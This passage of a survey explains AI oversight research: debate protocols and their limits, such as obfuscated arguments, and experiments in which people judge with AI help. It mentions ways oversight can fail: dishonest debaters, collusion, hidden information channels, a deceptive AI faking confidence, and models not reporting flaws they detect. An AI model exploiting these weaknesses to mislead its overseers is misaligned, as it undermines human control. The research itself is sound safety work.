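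Large numbers provide an example where both sides know that the conclusion is false. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes, and nobody has published its factors. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without revealing the factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater splits the numbers up to the square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a prime factor. The critic knows that one of these claims is false, but if it could tell which one at every split, it could factor the number. In the prime-counting debate, the method depended on the critic always knowing which range to challenge.

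The honest debater needs a long proof to argue that the quick test works. The dishonest debater can reply that this proof must contain a mistake, though it can't say where, which is the same complaint the honest debater makes about the dishonest argument. Every step the judge checks in the honest proof is correct, but so is almost every step of the dishonest argument.

No simple rule handles arguments whose flaw nobody can find. If the judge accepts any argument until someone shows her a flaw, a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument. If she rejects an argument because the opponent is confident that it contains a flaw, a dishonest debater can defeat any long honest argument by claiming to be confident.

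In this example, the judge might realise that factoring is much harder than following a textbook proof, so a critic's failure to find the flaw is weaker evidence that the argument is sound. Barnes and Christiano accept this and don't think RSA-2048 would defeat a real debate. A reader of their post suggested that the honest debater could always argue that its opponent's argument is of the suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may rest on having solved many problems and feeling that one approach will get messy, and a lay judge can't check that feeling.

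Honest arguments also get long when an expert has to justify every intuition to a layperson. One honest physics argument already had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The players' largest disagreement at the end of a branch was over whether a claim was nearly 100 percent or 96 percent likely, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure for the honest player to win. Such small differences matter because 30 independent claims that are each 96 percent likely have only about a 29 percent chance of all being true.

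Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computing power. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the trustworthy conclusions lie in MA, the class of problems where a prover gives one written proof to a fast checker, which can use randomness to accept or reject it. Most computer scientists believe MA is far smaller than PSPACE, which the original debate theorem reached by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. Iterated amplification has the same weakness, since breaking down a question can produce subquestions that the model can't answer.

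### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem in 2023 with *doubly-efficient debate*. The proponent writes out all its reasoning in steps small enough for a person to judge. The critic reads them all and disputes one, and the judge checks only that step. An obfuscated argument fails because the critic reads until it reaches the false step. For an argument of T steps, the honest side's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgments stays constant.

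*Debate is efficient with your time* shows that a judge can settle a debate about a computation with about a million elementary logical operations by reading only 23 bits. Twenty bits identify the operation the critic disputes, and the other three give its claimed result and two inputs. Only the judge saves time, since one debater still has to write out a million results and the other has to check them.

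Doubly-efficient debate requires a system to write out its full argument for people, even if it reached its conclusion through a shortcut of its own. That argument is sometimes too long for anyone to write. In the pull-request example, the coding system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

People also disagree with each other, so the protocol asks the proponent to predict what share of them would agree with a claim. For example, in a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, the proponent leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the critic disputes this, human raters examine the study, and the proponent wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

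Small errors in these predictions can add up over a long argument, so the guarantee needs a limit K on their combined effect. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final result may shift by at most K points. The number of human judgments grows with K², so the judge saves nothing once K reaches about the square root of T. The number is constant for a given K, but it can still be large. Even for K = 1, the published protocol calls for around 20 million human answers about the disputed step, though its constants were chosen to make the proof work and a practical version could probably use far fewer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* adds that the protocol's tolerance for small errors lets a winning debater convey information about something else, a little in each round.

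### An estimator that doesn't have to find the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to arguments too long to write out with *prover-estimator debate*, which they first published in June 2025. An estimator takes the place of the critic. It says how likely each claim is to be true, and the proponent has to show that an estimate is wrong:

1. The proponent answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
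2. The proponent says whether this probability is too high or too low, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims. If these imply a different figure for the main claim, in the direction the proponent predicted, the proponent earns a reward.
4. The proponent picks a sub-claim and the process repeats. In the last round, a person's judgment replaces the estimates.

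Suppose the proponent has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither side knows which one it is. The estimator says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90 percent chance of being true. It therefore gives the overall conclusion almost no chance of being true. To challenge this, the proponent must pick a claim and show that the estimate for it is wrong. It will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is only 10 points too low. If it repeats the trick inside that claim, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so the proponent earns very little.

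A code reviewer who can't find a bug can do something similar by noticing where bugs are likely and asking for tests there.

The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists and doesn't need much more computation than the proponent, as long as each step has few sub-claims. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims per step. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs the estimator by consulting the true answers. Developers don't have those answers, so they would have to rely on training to find an estimator.

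The protocol can also reject honest arguments. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 100 steps all being correct. A dishonest estimator can say that exactly one is wrong and that each has a 99 percent chance of being right. Every estimate is off by only 1 percentage point, so the honest proponent has almost nothing to attack, even though the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion.

An honest proponent can therefore count on winning only with a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, however the errors are related. The 100-step argument has a ρ of 100, because a 1 percent chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to change.

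The first definition of stability contained a mistake that undermined the proof of the main theorem. It used *conditional* probabilities (how likely a sub-claim is given the answers to others) instead of *marginal* probabilities, which consider each sub-claim on its own. The two can be very different. Suppose ten studies used the same instrument, which has a 5 percent chance of having been faulty, and a fault would make all their results wrong. Each study has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, but if one is wrong, the others certainly are too. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper, dated July 2026, adds them as authors. The 2023 theorem about noisy judges is better protected against such mistakes because a version of it has also been proved in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

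Without stability, true claims may lose, but an honest estimator can still beat false ones. This guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and only for an estimator adapted to the particular proponent it faces. If training works, the proponent should end up honest on all but a small fraction of questions, though a single debate can still give the wrong result.

### Random checks in the right places

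Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, removed both of these limits in October 2026. Their protocol covers the same stable problems and has simpler rules:

1. The proponent breaks its claim into sub-claims and says which are true.
2. The critic calculates how easily a few wrong answers could overturn the conclusion. If this sensitivity is above a limit set in advance, the proponent loses.
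3. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that one.
4. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the last sub-claim. The proponent wins if its answer matches hers.

Suppose a research agent claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept this if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and the agent says that 66 of them meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the agent is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic that knows nothing about the papers can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, slightly more than 1/4, of finding one the agent is wrong about.

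A single paper may be too hard for a person to judge, so the agent supports its answer about each paper with 99 smaller claims, and each of those with 99 more. If the agent claims a two-thirds majority every time, the critic has at least a 1/4 chance at each of the three levels of following the error to another false claim. It therefore has at least a 1/64 chance of catching the agent in one run. The chance of missing the error in 293 independent runs is at most (63/64)²⁹³, just under 1 percent. Searching the whole tree would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 claims.

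If the agent says that only 50 of the 99 papers support its claim, a single wrong paper among the 50 would overturn the majority. The critic would have to check all 50 to be sure. With three levels like this, the critic's chance of catching an error could fall to 1/125,000 per run. The protocol therefore makes the agent lose if the critic shows that the majority is too narrow, even if all 50 papers are sound.

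The critic measures this with *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from the study of how many queries an algorithm must make. A *sensitive block* is a set of answers such that flipping all of them would reverse the conclusion. When 66 papers support the claim, any 17 of them form such a block. The critic gives each answer a weight so that every sensitive block weighs at least 1 in total and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. That smallest sum is the fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the stability number ρ. Here each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. When only 50 papers support the claim, each has a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

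The critic picks answers with probability proportional to their weights, which works for any agreed rule for combining the evidence. If the conclusion is false, correcting all of the proponent's false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so the critic picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

The weights are especially useful when some evidence matters more than the rest. Suppose the claim also requires a dataset to be genuine. The dataset needs a weight of 1 because it could overturn the conclusion by itself. The papers keep their weights of 1/17, so the total rises only from about 3.9 to 4.9, and the critic checks the dataset about a fifth of the time.

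An honest critic doesn't need to know which answers are false or adapt to its opponent. Honest play is a *dominant strategy* for both sides, meaning neither can do better by playing differently, whatever the other does. The guarantee also holds for each individual question, even in the worst case. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but their results are entirely theoretical.

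For the three-level example, the methods divide the work between people and AI systems very differently:

| Method | Human judgments | AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Search the whole tree | 970,299 | None |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 1, if human answers never vary | Write out and check the whole tree |
| The protocol of Li and colleagues | 293 | Up to 297 answers per run, or about 87,000 in total |

If the proponent wins all 293 runs, the judge has good reason to accept the claim after looking at 293 small pieces of evidence. She has no overview of the rest of the evidence, so she can evaluate the claim but not understand it.

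### Why a black box limits every protocol

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better under the same conditions. If the best available breakdown has n levels and every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any checker that is right at least 99 percent of the time needs at least 0.98 × ρⁿ human answers. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 63 answers, so 293 is within a factor of five of the minimum. The limit holds even if the checker can see the whole tree of claims, has help from an honest critic and can question the proponent freely.

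The proof compares two possible sets of human answers. A checker that asks only a few questions must leave some sensitive block of answers mostly unexamined. Flipping just those answers reverses the correct conclusion, but the checker usually gives the same verdict, so it must often be wrong in one of the two cases.

This reasoning treats human judgment as a *black box*. The checker can't examine how a person reached an answer or assume that her answers follow any pattern, so one answer is no evidence about the next. Real people are more predictable. Someone who accepts a method in one paper will usually accept it in another, and a protocol that used such regularities might need fewer questions. Li and colleagues think further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption, but they doubt that anyone could drop it completely, as classical interactive proofs do.

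### One prover and a procedure fixed in advance

The single-prover method of Chen and colleagues relies on spot checks, so it doesn't need a critic to find a flaw. But it works only for robust computations, where a few wrong human answers can't change the result, so it doesn't apply to obfuscated arguments with a single hidden flaw.

The prover might try to change its answers once the checks begin, especially if some questions depend on earlier answers. To prevent this, one version of the method has the prover commit to its list of questions and answers with a cryptographic fingerprint. The prover can't feasibly find a different list with the same fingerprint, but only if its computing power is limited. Another version works against provers with unlimited computing power but needs more human answers when the questions build on each other in many layers.

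Li and colleagues show that robustness is a special case of low sensitivity. The dataset example has low sensitivity but isn't robust, since one answer in 100 can overturn the conclusion. Someone choosing answers uniformly at random would need to check 99 of the 100 for a 99 percent chance of including the dataset. With the weighted choices, 21 checks give a 99 percent chance of catching a false conclusion.

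Chen and colleagues' method also requires a complete description of the procedure before it starts, while a debater can break down a question during the debate. They leave open how to verify tasks that people don't know how to do themselves, including many they would want to give to advanced AI.

Another method needs only one query. It works if the source of answers follows a strict algebraic pattern, so that a prover who lies anywhere will be wrong at almost every point the verifier might check. Programmers can extend a database to fit such a pattern. With human judgment, though, the randomly chosen question would usually be meaningless, as it would in Shamir's method.

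### Learning from a judge who makes mistakes

Li and colleagues treat the human answers as correct by definition. But in practice judges make mistakes, and if a judge wrongly rejected one true statement in a hundred, even a completely honest proponent would lose about three of the 293 runs. A single loss would no longer prove that a claim is false, and the judge would need more runs to distinguish her own mistakes from the proponent's.

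Wrong verdicts can do more damage while the debaters are still learning how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier theory mostly analysed debaters who already know this. In their model, the debaters have to learn it over many rounds. In each round, one debater proposes an answer to a new question, both make arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. Nobody tells the debaters the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues count how often the proposed answer is wrong.

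Let d be the smallest number of mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee not to exceed when every verdict is right. Lechner and colleagues construct problems for which k wrong verdicts can force any learner to make on the order of dk mistakes. A randomised method keeps the expected number to at most 16dk, so the worst case can't be much worse than this.

Wrong answers do much less damage in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each round. Up to constant factors, the learner makes at most k + √(kL) + L mistakes, where k is the number of wrong answers it sees and L measures the difficulty of the problem. If k is 100 and L is 10, the bound is about 142. In learning from debate, 100 wrong verdicts could produce around 1,000 mistakes when d is 10. Over 10,000 questions, a judge who is wrong 1 percent of the time could therefore leave the system wrong about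 10 percent of the time. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how close real training comes to them, but a learner that never sees the correct answers cannot directly detect how far a bad verdict has misled it.

The debaters' goals also matter. Whatever a critic does, it loses every round against a proponent that is always right. So if developers judge the critic only by its worst-case losses, every strategy looks equally good, including agreeing with everything. In one example, a critic judged this way leads to wrong answers in at least a quarter of the rounds on average. If developers instead count only the losses the critic could have avoided, the expected number of mistakes in the whole run is at most 1.5.

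Lechner and colleagues also give an example in which cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opposed debaters can be wrong half the time, and they suggest that developers explore cooperation. But the limit of 16dk in their model depends on the cooperating debaters sharing the goal of finding the truth. Applying this result to oversight assumes much of what debate was supposed to ensure. Irving and colleagues had rejected joint rewards because they feared collusion.

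### Which arguments people can still check

A critic can check any argument short enough to write out in full, however delicate it is. A longer argument remains checkable if its conclusion has more support than it needs at every level and the system can correctly judge the sub-claims. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano already suspected that people could trust only arguments small enough or robust enough for a random search to find a flaw. The later theorems turn this suspicion into conditions that people can calculate, at least when everyone agrees on how the evidence combines.

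The recursive protocols reject long, delicate arguments even when they are true. A false argument can have the same structure and differ in a single answer, and nobody knows where to look for it. The judge would find almost every step correct in both, so she can't accept the true one without also accepting many false ones. Rejecting both protects against false acceptance, but some good actions never get approval.

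Software security shows how serious this burden could be. A program is secure only if every part of it is, so ρ is 1,000 for a program with 1,000 functions that could each contain a hole, and the critic might as well read them all. The developer needs only one sturdier argument for the same conclusion, and can sometimes find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest providing many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any single test. Training should favour sturdier arguments because unstable ones lose. But tests are better at showing that a program usually works than at showing that nobody can break it.

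Mathematical proofs are delicate too, but a computer can check them if someone writes them in a language such as Lean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the optimistic possibility that every relevant problem is either precise, like a proof, or stable, like a conclusion drawn from many experiments. Debaters could then submit formal proofs for the precise parts and debate the rest. A legal contract fits neither description, because one bad clause can ruin it and only people can judge which clauses are bad. Li and colleagues reply that people should distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy judgments if changing a single judgment would change its conclusion. This advice is sensible, but the client still needs a contract in which every clause is right.

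Anyone who bases a safety case on these protocols would have to show that the important claims about an AI system have checkable arguments, which the theorems don't establish. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no such arguments. They thought that to supervise systems that make these decisions, people would need either a narrower class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or some reason to trust what a model has learned from its data without checking each case.

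## Experiments with people judging alongside an AI assistant

Only experiments can show whether real people judge better with an AI system's help. The theorems about debate don't settle this, because they describe what a judge can conclude if her own answers are mostly right. Researchers need to know the correct answers to score such an experiment, but oversight matters most for questions whose answers nobody knows.

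### The sandwiching design

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, proposed a way around this problem in 2021, and Anthropic turned it into an experimental design in 2022. Researchers call it *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts know what the task is and try to do it well, but lack some knowledge or skill it requires. The model has most of that knowledge but doesn't reliably use it as people want. The experts, who can judge the results properly, take no part until the end.

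Suppose a group of people with no medical training wants a language model to give sound medical advice. The model was trained on more research than any doctor could read, along with outdated studies and a lot of nonsense from social media. The group can question the model, retrain it, or accept only the answers it gives consistently, but they are not allowed to consult a doctor or a medical textbook. When they are satisfied, doctors score the advice. If it is poor, the researchers change the method and try again.

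Researchers treat the doctors' scores as correct because doctors can understand the advice they are judging. The doctors roughly fill the role of the imaginary judge in Google DeepMind's target for amplified oversight, so researchers can directly compare an expert's verdict with a non-expert's. The researchers hope to find methods reliable enough to work on the first attempt, without an expert to correct mistakes.

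Most experiments simplify the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using questions with known answers so that no expert has to take part at the end.

A person with an AI assistant can succeed in three ways that are easy to confuse. She can score higher than she would alone, score higher than the model, or know which of her verdicts are right. She can do the first by copying every answer from a better model, but to beat the model she has to contribute something herself. Knowing which verdicts are right matters because an overseer has to decide which actions to allow and which to investigate further.

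### Approving the parts and judging the whole

OpenAI ran an early experiment of this kind before Anthropic set out the full design. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used a simple form of recursive reward modeling to train a model to summarise novels with feedback from people who hadn't read them. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. At each level, people compared two summaries of the same input and chose the better one. Above the lowest level, that input was the model's own earlier summaries, so the raters didn't have to read the book. Collecting feedback from people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

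For the final test, the researchers paid people to read 40 popular books from 2020, with two readers per book. The readers wrote their own summaries and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15 percent. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones.

Summaries of whole books also scored much lower than the summaries the model produced at any single step. Errors had built up from level to level where raters couldn't see them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal. A rater one level up would read about the proposal in the lower-level summary and might well penalise a summary that left it out.

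She could catch this error by tracing the claim back to the original passage. But tracing claims wouldn't reveal a missing love affair that builds through dozens of small hints, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. Every summary could be a fair account of its input, and the summary of the book would still miss its main theme. Wu and colleagues conclude that dividing a task may be fundamentally limiting when its parts can't be done independently, and they leave open which tasks can be divided well.

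### Help with finding flaws

An assistant can also point out flaws in the work instead of dividing it up. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid raters to list every flaw they could find in a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Half the time, the raters also saw up to eight critiques from a model. They listed about 50 percent more flaws with the critiques than without them.

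People who see more critiques may accept more bad ones. To rule this out, the researchers had some raters write misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw known to its writer. Other raters found the hidden flaw 27 percent of the time on their own and 45 percent of the time with the model's critiques. The share of listed flaws that the writers judged valid was about the same without critiques (73 percent) as with them (71 percent). The critiques therefore made people better judges, but people still missed more than half the hidden flaws.

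The critic was also trained from the same model as the summariser, so Saunders and colleagues could compare how well one model recognises a poor summary with how well it explains what is wrong. They found no clear sign that the gap between these abilities narrowed as models grew. Larger models may therefore still detect flaws that they don't report, so a lack of criticism is weaker evidence of a good summary than it seems.

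Two years later, OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested AI critics on computer code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and checked that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did.

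In one example, a program is supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It checks whether the file's location begins with those characters, so a file in a folder called "/safedir_private" would also pass. A reviewer could easily overlook this mistake, but she can confirm it in seconds once the critic points it out.

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques tended to include more real bugs and more nonexistent ones. Contractors who edited the critic's comments often deleted some and less often added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, mainly because the contractors filtered the critic's comments.

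McAleese and colleagues planted bugs because they doubted that contractors could otherwise tell good critiques from bad ones. Contractors might be unable to check an obscure complaint, or might not notice that a critique had missed a serious problem. They agreed with each other less about critiques of code without planted bugs. Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in more than 80 percent of comparisons on planted bugs, but in only 63 percent on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, which tended to be easier for people to spot.

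### Beating the model as well as the unaided person

Anthropic used two sets of multiple-choice questions in its first sandwiching experiment. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, up to professional level. QuALITY contains questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes to answer. Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with a chat assistant and another 100 without it.

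Without help, participants answered 57 percent of the exam questions and 49 percent of the story questions correctly. The model alone scored 66 and 67 percent at best. With the model's help, participants scored 75 and 77 percent, better than they or the model did alone. Published estimates for experts were higher still, at 90 percent for the exams and 93.5 percent for the stories.

These averages leave out two people, one who scored 84 percent on the exams without help and one who scored 89 percent on the stories without help. The researchers excluded them because the design requires people who know less than the model. That is reasonable, but it also makes it harder to see when assistance fails to help.

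Participants said they asked the model for individual facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation between questions to see whether the model contradicted itself.

This questioning may not explain the gain. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer an exam question correctly if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. The researchers suggest that participants often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model.

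A person can score higher with a model than either would alone by answering the questions she knows and copying the model on the rest. Suppose she knows the answers to 30 percent of the questions and, when working alone, guesses among four options on the others, for a score of 47.5 percent. The model is right 60 percent of the time, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. With the model she scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72 percent, even though she never evaluates its answers. Her advantage over the model disappears if it also correctly answers every question she knows.

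The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this, since harder questions may simply lead to longer conversations. So Recchia and colleagues ran a new experiment with questions on subjects that participants would know little about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model alone answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. The instructions taught participants the questioning strategies from Anthropic's experiment.

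Participants were right 55 percent of the time before talking to the model and 71 percent afterwards. The model's answers were right 75 percent of the time, so participants would have done better by copying them all.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly after their conversation. In 20 of these cases, the model gave the right answer this time. In another 40, the participant drew out a contradiction or pieced together the right answer from several replies. Questioning therefore corrected about one in five of the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues warn that questioning would work less well on a model that was skilled at deception or whose false beliefs were all consistent with each other.

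Their result fits a review they cite by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone. People tended to improve the result when they were better at the task than the AI system, but scalable oversight is meant for situations where the AI system is better.

### Becoming surer of wrong answers

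In Anthropic's experiment, talking to a model raised people's confidence on the exam questions more than their accuracy. Average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent, while accuracy rose from 57 to 75 percent. The researchers also combined participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence. When the combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right only 81 percent of the time on the exams and 88 percent on the stories.

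*Calibration error* measures the gap between how confident people are and how often they are right. The assistant raised this error from 6 to 12 points on the exam questions but cut it from 17 to 7 points on the stories. One possible reason is that participants could ask the assistant for a quotation and look it up in the story, while under the exam rules they had nothing to check its claims against.

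Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain for their second study, and each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it with access to the whole internet. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. For example, one question asked for the correct Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the list included looking up the two verbs that distinguished the options.

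This structured help made no significant difference. People who had it were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those who saw only the model's answer. The model alone scored 75 percent. A separate group of ten people, who researched the questions without AI, also scored 73 percent, and two of the ten did better than all 106 people in the main study. The main group spent roughly 1,700 hours on research, if everyone used the suggested time, and their final answers were no more accurate than the ones they started with.

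The help may have been poor, since experts thought that only about 40 percent of the suggested points would be useful to a non-expert. The study shows that this list didn't work, but not whether a better one would.

The research did make people more confident in the model's answer, including when the answer was wrong. This happened even in the second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what we already believe. A person may check one claim in the model's argument, find it true, and become more confident in the conclusion, even though the mistake is elsewhere. This habit would make it easy to mislead people with an obfuscated argument, since nearly every step in it is true.

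Hiding the model's answer from evaluators may not help, because they can often guess it. For example, someone investigating whether a model shares its developers' goals already knows that it will probably answer yes.

### Letting people judge where the AI is unsure

People and AI systems can also divide the cases, with each giving the verdict on some of them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Careful human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

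The AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people recruited online and 80.6 percent for a majority vote among several of them. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while the human vote was right 71.3 percent of the time. The researchers therefore used the human vote for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest. This gave about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone and raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

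The method works if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy and if people don't struggle with exactly the same sentences as the AI. Both conditions could fail for an AI trying to deceive people, because it could keep them from checking a false verdict by reporting high confidence in it. The researchers chose the 62 percent cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain on new sentences might be smaller.

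### Showing the evidence and hiding the verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested how best to help people with the uncertain sentences. They compared one unassisted group with nine groups that saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, with an average of 72 people per group. People who saw search results and selected quotations were right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for people working alone. No other form of help produced a significant improvement.

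Splitting the sentences by whether the AI was right explains why. When its verdict was correct, people who saw its quotations, reasoning and verdict reached about 85 percent accuracy, compared with 71.3 percent for people working alone. When its verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone. This is *over-reliance*, in which people follow an assistant's mistakes on questions they would otherwise have got right. Showing only the verdict and a confidence score, without any explanation, had the same effect.

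Showing people the AI's quotations without its verdict raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0 percent, not significantly different from the 61.5 percent for people working alone. People apparently benefited from the quotations without being misled by the AI's verdict.

In Recchia and colleagues' first study, arguments for both answers also made people less deferential. The half of participants who read them before talking to the model moved less towards its answer and were more accurate on the questions it had got wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall. Their probability estimates were worse, because the model was right three times out of four and trusting it was a fairly good policy. Jain and colleagues' participants gained nothing from seeing arguments for both verdicts, possibly because there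 was so much text that they ignored it.

The fact-checking result may also explain why the research suggestions in *Confirmation bias* failed. Participants there received leads only after reading the model's conclusion and its argument for it. In the successful fact-checking condition, participants received the evidence itself and no conclusion. The tasks also differed in other ways, so an experiment would have to vary only this feature to settle the question.

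Jain and colleagues repeated the test with quotations and several raters per sentence. They got their best result, 91.3 percent accuracy, by combining the raters' majority vote with the AI's confident verdicts. Some raters had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may account for part of the gain.

Practice changed the results in a later round. By then, unassisted people from the same pool were individually right 82.7 percent of the time on the full set, up from 75.1 percent. Quotations no longer helped them on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate. A company that tested its assistant on beginners and kept using it as they gained experience could make its oversight worse without noticing. Dividing the sentences between the AI and unassisted people still worked, reaching 90.3 percent accuracy.

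### Asking people what they want before the work starts

People can also guide an AI system before it does the work. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, designed a system for people who want software but don't know how to specify it. It takes a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" and divides the project into a tree of small decisions. For each one, the user picks or ranks a few options, or says she doesn't care or doesn't know. The system uses her answers to revise the remaining questions, then writes a requirements document for a coding model to follow.

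The researchers used AI to write detailed requirements for 37 existing websites and treated these as what the user secretly wanted. They then counted how many of the hidden requirements appeared in each finished document. With GPT-5, the share was 67 percent, compared with 50 percent after an ordinary conversation and 48 percent with no conversation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 55 percent, compared with 36 percent after a conversation, which is the 54 percent improvement the paper reports. But Google's coding tool reached 46 percent without asking any questions, so the gain over that simpler method was about 19 percent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain over having no conversation was only 2 percentage points.

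Another AI model played the user in these tests, and an AI judge scored the documents. One hired non-expert also used the system on ten cases, and the scores rose as that person answered more questions. The study is good evidence that small questions can draw out a hidden list of requirements. It provides little evidence about people, because a simulated user with the full list can always answer, while real customers often discover what they want only when they see the result.

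The method also leaves some decisions outside the user's control. If she says she doesn't know how the site should store passwords, the system has to decide for her. A high overall score doesn't mean she could judge that decision. Zhou and colleagues add that the system may build on an early misunderstanding and settle on the wrong goal. They advise against using it where safety is critical.

### Accuracy is not understanding

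The experiments with right and wrong answers show how much the result depends on the comparison:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (Anthropic) | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Timed story questions (Anthropic) | 49% | 67% | 77% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban, by conversation (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Similar questions, with online research (Recchia and colleagues) | 73% | 75% | 74% |
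| The same, with AI research suggestions (Recchia and colleagues) | 73% | 75% | 73% |
| Uncertain sentences, with quotations (Jain and colleagues) | 69% | 61% | 73% |
| All sentences, divided between people and AI (Jain and colleagues) | 81% | 88% | 91% |

AI help usually makes people more accurate than they are without it, unless they have time to research the question properly. It much less often makes them more accurate than the AI alone. In the table, this happened when people had knowledge the model lacked, could check its claims against a text, or judged only the cases that were hard for the model. Each of these advantages may shrink as models improve.

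None of these studies measured whether people understood the answers they accepted. The critique experiments came closest, because participants had to state what was wrong with a summary or a program. Someone who can explain a flaw understands at least why the work is bad, but nobody tested whether participants who found no flaw understood why the work was good. Some of Recchia and colleagues' participants wrote down how they had reached their answers, but the study scored only the answers and participants' confidence in them.

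Researchers could test understanding fairly easily. After a participant judged a question about contract law, the researchers could change one fact in the case and ask for a new verdict without the model. Someone who had followed the reasoning could often adapt it, while someone who had trusted the model would be guessing. The interviews that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI research would also test understanding. Without such a test, a score of 75 percent could come from people who learned some contract law or from people who learned when to defer to the model.

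### Every task had an answer key

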